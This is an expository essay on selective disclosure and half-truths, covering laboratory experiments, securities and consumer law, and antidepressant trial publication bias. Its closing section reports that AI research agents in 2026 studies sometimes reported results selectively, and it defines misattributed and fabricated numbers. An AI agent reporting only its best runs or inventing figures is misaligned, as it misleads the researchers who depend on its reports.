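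Two of the best-known studies compare what sellers disclosed by choice with what they disclosed once they had to. Mathios (2000) looked at nutrition labels on salad dressing, and Jin and Leslie (2003) looked at hygiene grade cards in restaurants. Farina and colleagues cite both as evidence that sellers conceal more than the theory predicts. Jin and colleagues note that many foods carried no nutritional information before the law required it, and that many restaurants did not post their grades unless they had to.

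Some of the usual explanations for nondisclosure fit these cases better than others. Some cities send inspected restaurants a grade card that they can put on the door. The restaurant then has evidence to show, and displaying it costs almost nothing, which counts against explanations based on disclosure costs or a lack of evidence. But some diners may never have heard of the grades, and others may not care about them. Similarly, a maker of salad dressing has little reason to advertise even a low fat content to customers who choose by taste. A missing label therefore doesn't prove that customers drew the wrong conclusion from its absence.

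Films provide a more direct test, because audiences and critics eventually see what the distributor kept back. Distributors sometimes release a film without showing it to critics first, and Brown, Camerer and Lovallo (2012) compared such films with those that critics had seen in advance. According to Jin and colleagues' summary, distributors withheld their weaker films from critics, and audiences did not fully infer that an unreviewed film was likely to be worse.

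Another explanation is that distributors consider a film's likely audience as well as its quality when deciding whether to withhold it from critics. If fans of a horror series ignore reviews, the distributor loses no ticket sales by withholding the latest instalment, and good sales need not mean that anyone failed to infer low quality from the missing reviews. A convincing comparison has to match films by genre and likely audience as well as by quality. Even then, the distributor may know something about a film's appeal that researchers cannot measure.

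Mutual fund advertising involves selection rather than silence. Koehler and Mercer (2009) found that fund companies promote their better performers, and the title of their paper calls the problem selection neglect. But an investor who buys the advertised fund may not have neglected the selection. The advertisement may have brought the fund to her attention, or she may believe that past winners keep winning and would have picked the same fund from a complete list. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to show investors identical returns and vary only what they know about how the company chose those returns.

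To address these rival explanations, researchers study silence in the laboratory, where they can make disclosure free and tell everyone which facts exist. The field studies show that firms behave as if withholding information benefits them, in markets where far more money is at stake.

### When experience closes the gap

In one version of the experiment by Jin and colleagues, participants switched roles at random and were told the secret number and their own payoff after every round. The table compares them with participants who kept one role and were told neither.

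| Rounds | No feedback: average guess after silence | No feedback: true average | Feedback: average guess after silence | Feedback: true average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–15 | 2.33 | 1.81 | 2.19 | 1.90 |
| 16–30 | 2.21 | 1.78 | 1.90 | 1.62 |
| 31–45 | 2.18 | 1.59 | 1.50 | 1.46 |

By the last 15 rounds, receivers who got feedback had almost completely closed the gap between their guesses and the hidden numbers. Those who had just guessed too high tended to guess lower the next time a sender stayed silent. Senders then had less to gain from hiding their 2s and reported more of them. Without feedback, receivers lowered their guesses a little, but the hidden numbers fell faster, so the error did not shrink. Switching roles does not explain the difference by itself, because participants who switched but got no feedback were still guessing 0.42 too high at the end.

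General information about senders helped participants less than personal experience did. After the 45 rounds, Jin and colleagues told some participants how many times senders in their session had reported and hidden each number, which was enough to work out the average hidden number. These participants then played five more rounds, but their guesses about hidden numbers did not fall significantly and, if anything, rose.

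After each round of the urn experiment, participants learned the colour of the urn and saw every ball the sender had drawn, but this feedback did not eliminate their errors either. In many versions receivers became more skeptical over time, but their guesses were still too high in the last 15 rounds.

A likely reason is that their feedback was harder to interpret. A receiver who guesses 2.5 and learns that the secret number was 1 can see that she guessed too high. A receiver who says that an urn is red with probability 0.64 and then learns that it was yellow may still have given the right probability. She can check it only against the share of red urns over many similar reports. Even after 25 such reports, that share would typically differ from the true probability by about ten percentage points through chance alone, which is as large as the error she needs to detect. The two experiments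 also differed in other ways, so this explanation is a conjecture.

Farina and Leccese cite some evidence from other studies that experience helps. In older market experiments, receivers' mistakes tended to disappear as participants learned, and a study of American streetcar companies in the 1890s found that learning increased disclosure.

Many buyers get no such lessons. Jin and colleagues point out that someone who buys a cereal soon finds out whether it is crunchy, and can apply the lesson the next week. But she cannot taste how clean a restaurant's kitchen was, and she may buy only a few houses or cars in her life. What she learns in one setting also may not help in another. Jin and colleagues describe an experiment by Li and Schipper in which participants had trouble applying what they had learned about disclosure when the set of possible facts changed.

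## Half-truths and silence in the law

Since people allow too little for what an adviser leaves out, courts sometimes hold the adviser responsible for their mistakes. Suppose a man is selling a piece of land and knows that the city plans to build three streets across it. He could mislead the buyer in three ways:

- He makes a false statement if he tells her that the city plans no streets there.
- He tells a half-truth if he says that the city plans two.
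- He commits a pure omission if he never mentions streets at all.

A buyer may pay too much whether she hears a lie, a half-truth or nothing. Under the common law, which judges in England, the United States and elsewhere have built up case by case, lies and half-truths can both be fraud, but silence usually is not.

The example of the streets comes from the Restatement (Second) of Torts, an influential summary of American common law. Langevoort's *Half-truths* (1999) quotes its section 529, under which a statement that is true as far as it goes is a fraudulent misrepresentation if the speaker knows or believes that what he left out makes it materially misleading. Massachusetts's model jury instructions, *Misrepresentation* (2021), also count a misleading half-truth as a false statement. Under section 551 of the Restatement, a person is liable for silence only if he had a duty to disclose,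 as a trustee does to the person whose money he manages. One such duty is to add whatever will keep a partial statement from misleading.

### Why half-truths and silence are treated differently

*The Moving Pieces of Corporate Disclosure* (Langevoort, 2025) begins with *Laidlaw v. Organ*, an 1817 US Supreme Court case. Organ learned that the War of 1812 had ended, which was sure to raise the price of tobacco, and bought a large amount from Laidlaw without telling him. Chief Justice Marshall held that Organ had no general duty to share the news. But Organ had also stayed silent when Laidlaw asked whether there was any news, which can mislead in a way that ordinary silence does not. Marshall sent that part of the case back for a decision on whether Organ had deceived Laidlaw.

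One reason to leave silence lawful is that people would spend less effort finding things out if they had to give away what they learned. Another is that a skeptical buyer can protect herself by assuming the worst about whatever the seller leaves out, which is the unraveling argument. A half-truth makes that harder because it gives her a reason not to ask. Langevoort (1999) could see little reason for the land seller to mention two streets and not the third except to lull the buyer into a false sense of security. The seller also appears honest because he volunteers facts against his own interest. Dziuda's skeptical investor would give such admissions no weight, but section 529 protects a buyer who trusts them.

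The buyer can recover her money even though she could have asked whether there were any other streets. Langevoort argued in 2025 that the rule saves people from having to cross-examine everyone they deal with. If a local gives a stranger perfect directions to a restaurant without mentioning that it has closed, the local has not cooperated in the way people normally expect. People expect less cooperation between hard bargainers, and less still between opponents in a lawsuit.

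In 1969 the highest court of Massachusetts said that a person who speaks about a given point must disclose all the material facts he knows that bear on it, according to Syfert's page on *Kannavos v. Annino*. This broad rule leaves open what counts as the same point. Langevoort asks what would happen if the land seller had mentioned every street the city planned, but not a neighbour's plan that would do just as much damage. Mentioning two streets implies that there is no third, but it is less clear that it implies anything about the neighbour.

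### Accurate figures in a false prospectus

In the English case *R v Kylsant*, the misleading impression came from a whole document. Lord Kylsant chaired the Royal Mail Steam Packet Company, a shipping group. In June 1928 the company published a prospectus for an issue of debenture stock, a form of long-term loan from investors, on which interest would cost £100,000 a year. The prospectus stated that the company's average annual balance over the past ten years would have covered this interest more than five times, and that the company had regularly paid dividends. These statements were accurate, and investors applied for more stock than the company was offering.

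A ten-year average conceals the order of the good and bad years. An average of £500,000 could mean £500,000 every year, or £2 million in each of the first three years and a loss of about £143,000 in each of the next seven. The company had profited greatly from the First World War but did badly afterwards, and in 1927 it made a trading loss of about £500,000.

The prosecution relied on an 1861 law that made it a crime for a company director to publish a written statement he knew to be "false in any material particular". According to extracts from the appeal judgment published by TaxTMI (1931), the trial judge told the jury that they did not have to find a false figure or a false word. But for fraud by concealment, the prosecution had to prove that the document was part of a deliberate scheme to deceive. The judgment also quoted an 1896 opinion that several statements can together give a false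 impression even if nobody can show that any of them is untrue.

The appeal court upheld the conviction in November 1931, though lawyers cite the case from the 1932 law reports. According to *Ample Evidence*, a newspaper report in Papers Past, the judges found that the figures seemed to disclose the company's position but concealed it. The prospectus did not mention that the company had paid its dividends out of wartime earnings. Kylsant went to prison for a year.

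The omission mattered because of the figures around it. A few years later, the High Court of Australia held that an investor could not cancel his purchase of shares merely because the prospectus left out information, unless a statute gave him that right.

### Half-truths under American securities law

Rule 10b-5(b) of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) prohibits untrue statements of material fact in connection with buying or selling securities. It also prohibits leaving out a material fact if the omission makes "the statements made" misleading. Investors can sue under the rule, often as a large group, but they must show that the company acted with intent to deceive or something close to it.

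The Supreme Court defined "material" in *TSC Industries v. Northway* in 1976. A shareholder complained that a company had asked for votes on a sale of its assets without fully explaining how much influence the buyer already had over it. The Court held that an omitted fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would see it as significantly altering the "total mix" of information available. It rejected a looser test, under which a fact was material if a shareholder might consider it important, because it feared that companies would protect themselves by burying shareholders in trivial information. Katten's *The Post-Macquarie Securities Fraud by Omission Landscape*, a law firm's survey, quotes the "total mix" test from a 1988 decision that extended it to Rule 10b-5.

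An opinion can be a half-truth too. Omnicare, a pharmacy company, told investors that it believed its contracts complied with the law. The government later sued it, and investors complained that Omnicare had not told them about its lawyers' concerns. In 2015 the Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion can mislead if the speaker omits facts about its basis, such as not having consulted a lawyer, that conflict with what a reasonable investor would assume. But the Court did not require a company to disclose every fact against its opinion, because reasonable investors know that people form opinions by weighing conflicting facts. If six senior lawyers approve a practice and one junior lawyer has doubts, for example, the company can leave out the doubts.

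*Omnicare* arose under a different provision, section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, which covers the documents companies file when they offer securities to the public. Section 11 also makes companies liable for leaving out facts they were required to state. Rule 10b-5(b) has no such wording, a difference that helped decide the next case.

### Macquarie v. Moab

Macquarie Infrastructure owned a business that stored liquids, including a fuel oil containing about 3% sulfur. In 2016 a United Nations agency adopted a 0.5% cap on sulfur in ships' fuel, to apply by 2020. Macquarie did not discuss the cap in its public offering documents. In February 2018 it announced that customers were renting less storage, partly because the market for this oil had declined, and its share price fell by about 41%. Investors argued that Item 303, an SEC rule that requires companies to describe known trends likely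 to affect their income, had obliged Macquarie to warn them.

In *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners, L. P.* (2024), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously held that pure omissions are not actionable under Rule 10b-5(b), even if the company had a duty to disclose. A plaintiff must first identify a statement that the omission makes misleading. Justice Sotomayor illustrated the difference between a pure omission and a half-truth with a child who doesn't tell his parents he ate a whole cake and one who tells them only that he had dessert. She added that the SEC can still enforce Item 303, the disclosure rule at issue. The Court declined to decide what counts as a "statement" or when a statement becomes a half-truth.

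Langevoort thinks the Court passed over a good half-truth claim. Suppose a company's report describes two threats to its business and leaves out a third. Investors know that Item 303 requires the company to describe every known trend of this kind, so they take the list as complete, just as the land buyer does with the two streets. In his view, the misleading statement is the company's whole answer to Item 303. The Court objected to a similar argument because, if investors could treat every required report as an implied claim of completeness, every omission of a required fact would be a half-truth and the additional words in section 11 would add nothing.

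The Court's reading of the rule's text is plausible, but its simplest example of a pure omission is much easier for investors to deal with than Macquarie's silence. In the example, a company files none of the required discussion of trends. Investors can see that gap and sell their shares or assume the worst. Langevoort accepts that a company that openly refused to answer would not be deceiving anyone. When an otherwise full report leaves out one item, investors can't see the omission, so a skeptical investor does not know what to discount for.

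He suggests that the SEC might close the loophole by making executives certify that, as far as they know, the report omits nothing material that the rules require. An executive who certified a report despite knowing of such an omission would be making a false statement, though investors still could not check the certificate themselves.

### How lower courts have applied the ruling

When *Macquarie* returned to the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York and two neighbouring states, the judges concluded that the Supreme Court had left their earlier analysis of the half-truth claims intact. Bloomberg Law's *Macquarie Half-Truth Claims OK'd After Supreme Court Ruling* reports that the investors had to drop their allegation that the company had simply failed to disclose the regulatory trend, but most of the suit survived. The Supreme Court's ruling seems to have changed how investors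 must frame their claims more than whether this company had to face them.

It is harder to decide how closely an omitted fact must relate to what the company said. At the Supreme Court, Macquarie's lawyer argued that the omitted fact must match the statement in both subject and specificity, while the investors' lawyer wanted a broad test of whether they concerned the same subject. In January 2026, the Sixth Circuit took a position close to Macquarie's in *Newtyn Partners, LP v. Alliance Data Systems Corporation*.

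Alliance Data spun off its LoyaltyOne division as a separate company. According to the court's account in FindLaw's *Newtyn Partners, LP v. Alliance Data Systems Corporation*, executives presented it to investors as a healthy business with long-term potential. It lost large clients and its share price collapsed, and investors complained that they had not been told about the lost customers. The court upheld the dismissal of their case. Katten's *Half-Truths* (2026) quotes its reasoning that a statement is not misleading if it and the omitted facts are on different "levels of generality". For an omission to make a statement misleading, the omitted facts need "a reasonably close fit" with what the company disclosed. Katten's commentator welcomes the decision as a limit on claims that define a statement's subject too broadly.

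Under this test, the vaguer a company's praise of itself, the less it is required to add. This would do little harm if investors read vague statements as skeptically as Grossman's customers do. But receivers in laboratory experiments were too trusting even of silence, so it seems risky to rely on investors to discount vague praise.

Vague language does not always protect a company. Casemine, a legal database, summarises a Second Circuit decision on channel stuffing, which means pushing more goods onto distributors than they can currently sell in order to inflate sales. The company had disclosed "promotions" in general terms. The judges held that this was not enough to defeat the half-truth claim at an early stage, before either side had proved its facts. The company was using its general disclosure as a defence, unlike the investors in *Newtyn*, who based their claim on a general statement.

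Investors may also have claims outside Rule 10b-5. In another Sixth Circuit case, a founder sold his stake without being told that the company intended to seek private-equity financing (State Bar of Michigan, *Boyd v. Northern Biomedical Research Inc.*, 2026). He lost his securities claims but, according to Mealey's *6th Circuit Finds Dispute Remains As To Some Claims In Suit* (2026), could still pursue a claim that the controlling members had breached their fiduciary duties, the special duties of loyalty they may have owed him.

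### Witnesses and consumers

A witness has much more freedom to mislead than a company selling shares. In *Bronston v. United States* (1973), a lawyer at a bankruptcy hearing asked the film producer Samuel Bronston whether he had ever had a Swiss bank account. Bronston replied that his company had held one in Zurich for about six months. This was true, but he had also held a personal account in Geneva for nearly five years.

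His answer suggested that he had never had an account of his own, just as "two streets" suggests there is no third. The Supreme Court nevertheless overturned his perjury conviction, because the statute covered only statements that the witness did not believe to be true. The Court left the questioner responsible for noticing an evasive answer and pressing for a full one, and it was wary of punishing witnesses for answers that are merely unresponsive. A lawyer in court expects evasion and, unlike most investors and consumers, can immediately ask another question.

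Consumer law puts more of the burden on the speaker. Under the 1983 deception policy of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), an omission can be deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and to affect their decisions. The FTC judges an advertisement by its overall impression and does not have to prove intent. But it distinguishes half-truths from pure omissions. In 1984, it found that a manufacturer had acted unfairly, but not deceptively, by failing to warn farmers adequately about hot fuel spurting from its tractors. Unfairness is a separate ground of liability.

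Article 7 of the European Union's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive goes further, because an omission can break the rule without making any statement misleading. A trader commits a misleading omission by leaving out "material information that the average consumer needs" for an informed decision, if this is likely to change what the consumer decides. Hiding the information, or giving it in an unclear or untimely way, can also be a misleading omission. The directive takes account of the limits of the medium and whether the trader made the information available elsewhere. A short advertisement therefore need not contain everything, but a trader has less excuse for leaving an important fact off its website.

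Two American states have written rules of this kind for companies that develop advanced AI. California's SB 53 prohibits a developer from making a "materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its frontier models", or about how it manages that risk. Large developers also may not make such statements about whether they follow their own published safety frameworks. The prohibition does not apply to statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. It could plausibly cover half-truths, but a developer that says nothing does not breach it. New York's RAISE Act, as signed in December 2025, explicitly covered some omissions too. It prohibited large developers from knowingly making "false or materially misleading statements or omissions" in or about the documents it required. New York amended the act in 2026 to bring it closer to California's, so the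 December wording may not match the rule that takes effect in January 2027.

### Ten facts from a thousand

Suppose an AI research agent tests a method a thousand times, and the developer selling the method publishes ten successful results. Each result is accurate and can be checked. Has the developer told a half-truth?

Whether ten true results mislead depends first on what they imply about the rest. The heading "Test results" implies that these are all the tests, or at least typical ones, while "Ten successes selected from 1,000 tests" implies neither. Every sentence under the first heading is true, but the implied claim about the other results may be false. In Kylsant's prospectus, the implied claim was that the past ten years were a fair guide to the company's present position.

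The missing facts should meet the "reasonably close fit" test without serious difficulty, because they come from the same tests as the results the developer published and are equally detailed. If he had written only that the method "shows great promise", the *Newtyn* approach might well protect him.

Materiality is harder to judge because it depends on how the buyer describes what is missing. At the earlier success rates, 70% for a good method and 30% for a bad one, a buyer who starts undecided and takes ten successes as the complete record puts the probability that the method is good at 0.9998. Adding one omitted failure lowers it to 0.9995, which would not change anyone's decision. A court that considered the missing results one at a time could therefore find each one immaterial. The material fact is the full tally of results, or the rule the developer used to choose the ten. If 700 of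 the thousand tests failed, the method is almost certainly bad.

This also answers the practical objection that selection can't be punished because nobody could publish everything. The developer can state the total number of results and the number of failures in one line. He does not need to list a thousand results, which would bury readers in the kind of trivia that worried the Supreme Court in 1976.

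A skeptical receiver approaches the ten results differently from a court. A court considers what a reasonable person was entitled to assume, and compares it with facts that came out later. The receiver has to decide before those facts come out, so she needs the report's likelihood ratio, and it has to allow for selection that she merely suspects. Suppose she thinks there is a 90% chance that the developer ran ten tests and published them all, and a 10% chance that he ran a thousand and published ten successes. The likelihood ratio is then

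(0.9 × 0.7¹⁰ + 0.1) / (0.9 × 0.3¹⁰ + 0.1) = 1.25

and the probability that the method is good is only 0.56. Even a good method succeeds ten times out of ten less than 3% of the time, while a developer with a thousand results can always find ten successes. A perfect record is therefore much more likely to come from selection than she might expect.

Her skepticism creates a problem for the court. If reasonable people assume that sellers pick their best results, they will infer nothing about the other 990 from ten successes, and the developer has arguably misled nobody. A dissenting judge made this kind of argument in a case against Facebook. The company had warned that its users' data might be misused, and investors alleged that it knew some already had been. The majority let their claim proceed, but the dissenting judge thought that a reasonable investor would not have taken the warning to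 mean that no significant breach had occurred. Langevoort replies that people may rely on the natural meaning of what a company tells them unless there is a clear signal not to.

Langevoort's position has a further advantage, because what a listener can safely assume depends partly on what courts punish. When courts excuse half-truths on the ground that sensible people expect them, they give people more reason to expect them. If the threat of liability cut the chance of selection in the example from 10% to 1%, the same ten successes would raise the buyer's probability to 0.79 instead of 0.56. An honest developer with ten real successes would also benefit, because the buyer would have less reason to confuse him with a dishonest one.

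## Duties to disclose everything

Courts deal with a half-truth after somebody has relied on it. Legislators and regulators can instead tell a sender beforehand what he must disclose. Their rules leave him different amounts of choice:

- A mandate to state particular items, such as a restaurant's hygiene grade, stops him from hiding those items. He can still pick and choose among his other facts.
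- A duty to state enough that the rest does not mislead controls what his statements imply. This is the half-truth rule, and he can avoid it by saying nothing.
- A duty to hand over the whole pool leaves him nothing to select, provided that he obeys it and the receiver can take in what he hands over.

A developer might test a method a thousand times and publish ten successes. If he were required to report the result on one named dataset, buyers would get one result he had not selected. The half-truth rule might make him add the number of failures, unless he chose to publish nothing. If he had to disclose all thousand results, buyers would not need to be skeptical.

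### Requiring a number of facts

A rule could also require the developer to publish at least ten results of his choice, but he would comply by publishing the same ten successes. Farina and colleagues argue that such rules do little when N is much larger than K, because senders already disclose as much as they have room for, as they did in the urn experiment.

When a sender has room to report every ball he holds, a duty to disclose everything makes him show the bad balls he would have hidden. But it also stops deception-averse senders from withholding a good ball when the urn is yellow, and that withholding helped receivers. Farina and colleagues estimate that the duty would slightly harm a receiver who reasons perfectly, lowering the correlation between the urn's colour and her best guess from 0.46 to 0.44 with one ball and from 0.73 to 0.69 with three. Real receivers might gain a little,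 because they interpret a ball better than an empty report. In a simulation of the one-ball game, their correlation stayed at 0.32 if they responded to each ball as before and rose to 0.34 if their guesses became correct on average.

Regulators can hardly ban selection itself. To prove it, they would have to audit how the sender chose his facts or find a pattern across many reports. Farina and colleagues discuss three indirect remedies, each with a drawback:

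- An employer can tell applicants which parts of their experience to describe. This shrinks the pool, but she may lose by it, just as a reader can learn less from one test than from the better of two.
- She can ask for two letters of recommendation instead of one. This helps her in theory, but not if she lacks the time to read more.
- She can ask for a summary, like a nutrition label or a bond rating. A summary loses information, and somebody has to check it.

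The experiment only partly supports the second remedy. When senders had ten balls, showing three instead of one raised the correlation between colour and actual guesses from 0.26 to 0.62, but there was no gain when they had fifty.

### Choosing the topic in advance

A receiver who can name the items she wants has to decide which ones to ask for. *Selected Facts* (Antic and Chakraborty, 2024) models a sender who advises her to accept or reject a proposal and must support his advice with a fact. Unlike most senders discussed so far, he commits in advance to which fact he will show in each situation. She knows this plan and follows his advice only if doing so is in her interest on average, given what he shows her. Before he makes the plan, she can announce which facts she will admit as support.

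In one of their examples, a bill helps or hurts each of three citizens, and all eight combinations are equally likely. The sender always wants the bill to pass and can prove its effect on one citizen. The receiver gets nothing if she rejects it.

| Who benefits from the bill | Receiver's gain if it passes |
|---|---|
| Nobody | −3 |
| One citizen | −1 |
| Citizens 1 and 2 | 1 |
| Citizen 3 and one other | 3 |
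| All three | 5 |

If she knew everything, she would pass the bill only when at least two citizens benefit, and would gain 1.5 on average.

If the sender chooses which citizen to discuss, he can get the bill passed every time. For instance, he proves that the bill hurts citizen 1 both when it hurts all three citizens and when it hurts only citizen 1. The decision-maker's loss of 3 in the first case balances her gain of 3 in the second, so she has no reason to reject the bill. Her average gain across all cases is 0.75, the same as if she had passed the bill without hearing any facts.

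If she accepts only facts about citizen 3, her average gain rises to 1.25. Choosing citizen 1 or 2 as the topic would give her 1. Antic and Chakraborty prove that fixing the topic is best for her whenever every combination of features can occur and the sender must always give a fact. She does not need to know how strongly the sender feels about each case.

The receiver may do better to leave the sender some choice when certain combinations cannot occur. Suppose, adapting another of their examples, that a proposal has two scores from 0 to 3, and at least one is always a 2 or a 3. Twelve combinations are possible, all equally likely. The receiver gains 1 by accepting a proposal with a 3 and loses 1 by accepting one without, so seven of the twelve are good and five are bad. The sender wants her to accept every proposal and can show her one score.

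| Scores she admits | Bad proposals she accepts |
|---|---|
| Either score, whatever it is | 5 |
| The first score only | 3 |
| Either score, if it is a 2 or a 3 | 2 |

If the receiver asks only for the first score, a good proposal with a 0 and a 3 looks the same as a bad one with a 0 and a 2. If she admits only 2s and 3s, the sender cannot show the 0. He can then pass off a bad proposal only by showing a 2 that some good proposal also has, and only two good proposals have one. She would prefer to admit only 3s, but the model requires her to admit at least one fact about every proposal.

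Now suppose that proposals with two low scores can also occur, and that both sides want to reject them. If the sender has to prove something about these proposals too, the receiver can do no better than fix one score as the topic. She should instead ask him for facts only when he recommends acceptance.

A summary can be even better. If the sender of the bill could prove whether a majority of citizens benefits, the receiver could ask for only that fact and decide as well as if she knew everything.

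### Clinical trials

A company that wants the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to approve a drug must report all its Phase II and III trials, which test whether the drug works. The FDA knows which trials exist because it receives the plan for each one before it begins. Doctors learn about drugs largely from journals, which may publish only some of the trials.

*Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner et al., 2008) compared the FDA's files with journal articles for 12 antidepressants. An update with the same title (Turner, Cipriani et al., 2022) did the same for four newer ones.

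| FDA's verdict, and what the journals showed | Older drugs | Newer drugs |
|---|---|---|
| Positive, published as positive | 37 | 15 |
| Positive, not published | 1 | 0 |
| Negative or questionable, published as such | 3 | 7 |
| Negative or questionable, published as positive | 11 | 2 |
| Negative or questionable, not published | 22 | 6 |
| All trials | 74 | 30 |

The FDA's files held 74 older trials, of which 51% were positive. Journals published 51 of the 74, and 48 of those (94%) appeared positive. The drugs looked 32% more effective in the journals than in the full set of trials.

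A doctor who knew about one of the older trials but found no report of it should have assumed its result was unfavorable, because 22 of the 23 unpublished trials were negative or questionable. But that assumption would not have protected her from being misled by the 11 trials that looked positive only in print.

Reporting improved for the newer drugs. In the update, the share of negative trials reported as negative rose from 11% for the older drugs to 47% for the newer ones. The update classifies the older trials slightly differently. Journal articles overstated the newer drugs' effect by 0.05 standard deviations, compared with 0.10 for the older drugs. With a narrower definition of which doses the FDA had approved, the overstatement for the newer drugs falls to about zero.

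Public registration may have contributed. All 22 of the newer trials with a registry number were published in some form, compared with two of the eight without one. But unregistered trials may have differed in other ways, and according to the update, lawsuits and publicity about antidepressants might have brought substantial improvement without new rules.

Registration helps because it lets readers see when a company may be withholding results. If a company registers twenty trials at the start and publishes three, readers can see that seventeen are missing and ask about them.

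A 2007 US law requires many clinical trials to be registered and their results reported. Gottfried (2026), in *FDA Sends Notices To More Than 2,200 Sponsors Regarding Unpublished Clinical Trial*, explains that sponsors must generally post results in a public database within a year of a trial's primary completion date. The law covers trials of FDA-regulated products with a connection to the United States, except Phase 1 drug trials.

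The FDA (2026) found no results in the database for 29.6% of the trials that very probably fall under the rule and are past their deadline. In March 2026 it sent reminders to more than 2,200 companies and researchers. According to FDA slides, an offender who does not correct a violation within 30 days of a formal notice can be fined up to $10,000 a day. But The Good Men Project's *In a Long-Awaited Move, FDA Enforces Trial Result Transparency* reports only eight such notices since 2017 and no fines. Russo (2026), in *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data*, reports that the FDA sent letters to Duchesnay and Addex in October 2026.

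Outsiders can spot breaches by comparing the registry with the results database. The Bennett Institute for Applied Data Science in Oxford runs a tracker, *Who's sharing their clinical trial results?*, that makes this comparison because the FDA does not publicly track compliance.

A missing result today is not always bad news. Till Bruckner, a scientist at the Karolinska Institute, told The Good Men Project that reporting can simply be overlooked. But the gaps do not seem to be random. In a study described by RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, companies published results from 94.4% of the efficacy trials they had to run after approval, but only 75% of the safety trials.

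### Prosecutors, absent opponents and partial quotations

In a criminal case, the police and the prosecutor usually gather most of the evidence, so the defence may not know what it hasn't been shown. John Brady, on trial for murder in Maryland, admitted taking part in the crime but said his companion had done the killing. His lawyer asked to see the companion's statements. The prosecution showed him several, but not the one in which the companion admitted the killing.

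In *Brady v. Maryland* (1963), the US Supreme Court held that a prosecutor violates the accused's right to due process by withholding favourable evidence that the accused has requested, if that evidence is material to guilt or punishment. This applies even when the prosecutor acted in good faith. Later decisions dropped the need for a request and extended the duty to evidence held by the police.

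The duty still doesn't require prosecutors to disclose everything they have. It covers only evidence that favours the accused, and courts treat such evidence as material only if there is a reasonable probability that disclosing it would have changed the result. The prosecutor has to judge this himself before the trial, when he presumably thinks the accused is guilty. But in *Kyles v. Whitley* (1995), the Court required judges to weigh withheld items together, so many small omissions, like the developer's 990 missing results, can add up to a violation.

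Breaches often come to light late, if at all. John Thompson spent 14 years on death row in Louisiana. About a month before his execution date, an investigator found a laboratory report that prosecutors had never given to his lawyers. It showed that the robber in an earlier case against Thompson had a different blood type from his. Some states, including North Carolina, now require prosecutors to open their files to the defence, so the defence depends less on their judgement.

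In an ordinary hearing, a lawyer generally does not have to volunteer facts that hurt his own client, because the opponent can present them. This reasoning fails if the opponent is absent. For example, a judge may freeze a bank account before its owner hears of the case, so that the owner cannot empty it first. Rule 3.3(d) of the American Bar Association's Model Rules, which states use as a template for their own, requires a lawyer in a hearing without the opponent to tell the judge all the material facts he knows that will help her make an informed decision, even if they hurt his client. The lawyer and his client may be the only people who know those facts. The account's owner can expose an omission once he gets his own hearing, but it may never be discovered if the proceedings stay secret.

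Rule 106 of the Federal Rules of Evidence relies on the opponent instead. If one side introduces part of a statement, the other side can have the court hear, at the same time, any other part that should in fairness be considered with it. Suppose a lawyer reads "I will sail at dawn" from a captain's letter. His opponent can insist that the jury also hear "if the doctor pays me first", without waiting for his own turn to present evidence. This exposes a selective quotation immediately, but only if the opponent knows what the rest of the letter says.

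### Too much to read

Ben-Shahar and Schneider (2011) argue in *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* that disclosure rules routinely fail because people do not read, understand or use what they receive. A single document may be too long, and there are so many that hardly anyone has time to study every loan agreement, privacy notice and medical consent form.

This objection is strongest when each person has to read the disclosures herself. A few researchers studied the FDA's files on antidepressants and published a comparison that any doctor could use, so patients did not have to read the files. Rivals and journalists can do the same for other products. But a borrower may have nobody else to read the terms of her particular loan.

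A sender can also use the receiver's limited attention to hide a fact. If he hands over forty test reports and she has time to read three, he can put the three most favorable on top. She then reads only what he selected, even though he disclosed everything.

The update by Turner and colleagues describes two trials of the antidepressant desvenlafaxine that had each failed to show a significant benefit. They were published only in a joint article, which combined their data and used a different method to deal with patients who dropped out. The combined result was positive. The article left the separate results out of the abstract and first reported them on the fifth page of the results section.

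A reader who has all forty reports can protect herself by choosing which ones to read. If she picks three at random, she can take them at face value, and the order of the reports no longer matters.

Reading a random sample of a file is little use when the case depends on one fact. A defence lawyer who reads 500 random pages of a 10,000-page file has a 5% chance of finding the one page that would clear his client. Jeffrey Skilling, the former head of Enron, argued that prosecutors had effectively hidden favourable evidence by giving him several hundred million pages. In 2009 the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected this argument, partly because he could search the file electronically and the prosecutors had pointed out documents they thought important. But it left open whether padding a file to hide something could breach the *Brady* duty.

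A fixed format can make facts harder to hide. The US trial database requires tables of primary and secondary outcomes and of adverse events, so readers know where to look for each.

### Less evidence to disclose

A sender who must disclose everything may gather less evidence. The developer in the earlier example ran ten tests when they were hidden and none when the reader could see them. A prosecutor may prefer not to write down what a doubtful witness tells him. A sender can also change what the evidence measures. Farina and colleagues cite research by Dranove and others, which found that public report cards for heart surgery led providers to avoid high-risk patients and left sicker patients worse off overall.

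A regulator can require a sender to produce evidence as well as disclose it. A drug company cannot avoid bad results by running no trials, because the FDA requires trials before it will approve a drug. The company might still skip a trial it does not need for approval, such as a comparison with a rival's drug. A duty to disclose everything is therefore likely to discourage less testing when somebody else decides how much the sender must do. If testing is voluntary, the regulator may have to pay for some of it or accept that there will be less. Disclosure does make each trial more useful, though, since other researchers can avoid repeating one that failed.

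## Selective reporting by AI advisers and research agents

Some researchers now leave part of their analysis to AI agents that write code, run it and report the results. Anthropic, which sells such an agent, surveyed 1,260 social scientists for *Coding agents in the social sciences* (2026) and found that 20% had adopted a coding agent in their work. An agent can run far more tests than it reports, and readers usually have no registry where they can check how many it ran. In studies from 2026, agents reported selectively in some settings but not in others, and the wording of the request made a large difference.

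### Selection, misattribution and fabrication

Suppose an agent runs a new method five times on one dataset, changing only the random starting values, and gets scores of 71%, 73%, 74%, 76% and 81%. The five runs average 75%, the same as the standard method's score, so the new method is probably no better. If the agent's paper reports only the 81%, the agent has selected its best result. If its best run had scored 76% and the agent had copied the 81% from a run on an easier dataset, it would have misattributed a real number. If no run had produced 81%, it would have fabricated the number.

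The theory of disclosure covers only selection. A misattributed or invented number is a false statement, even if the agent believes it.

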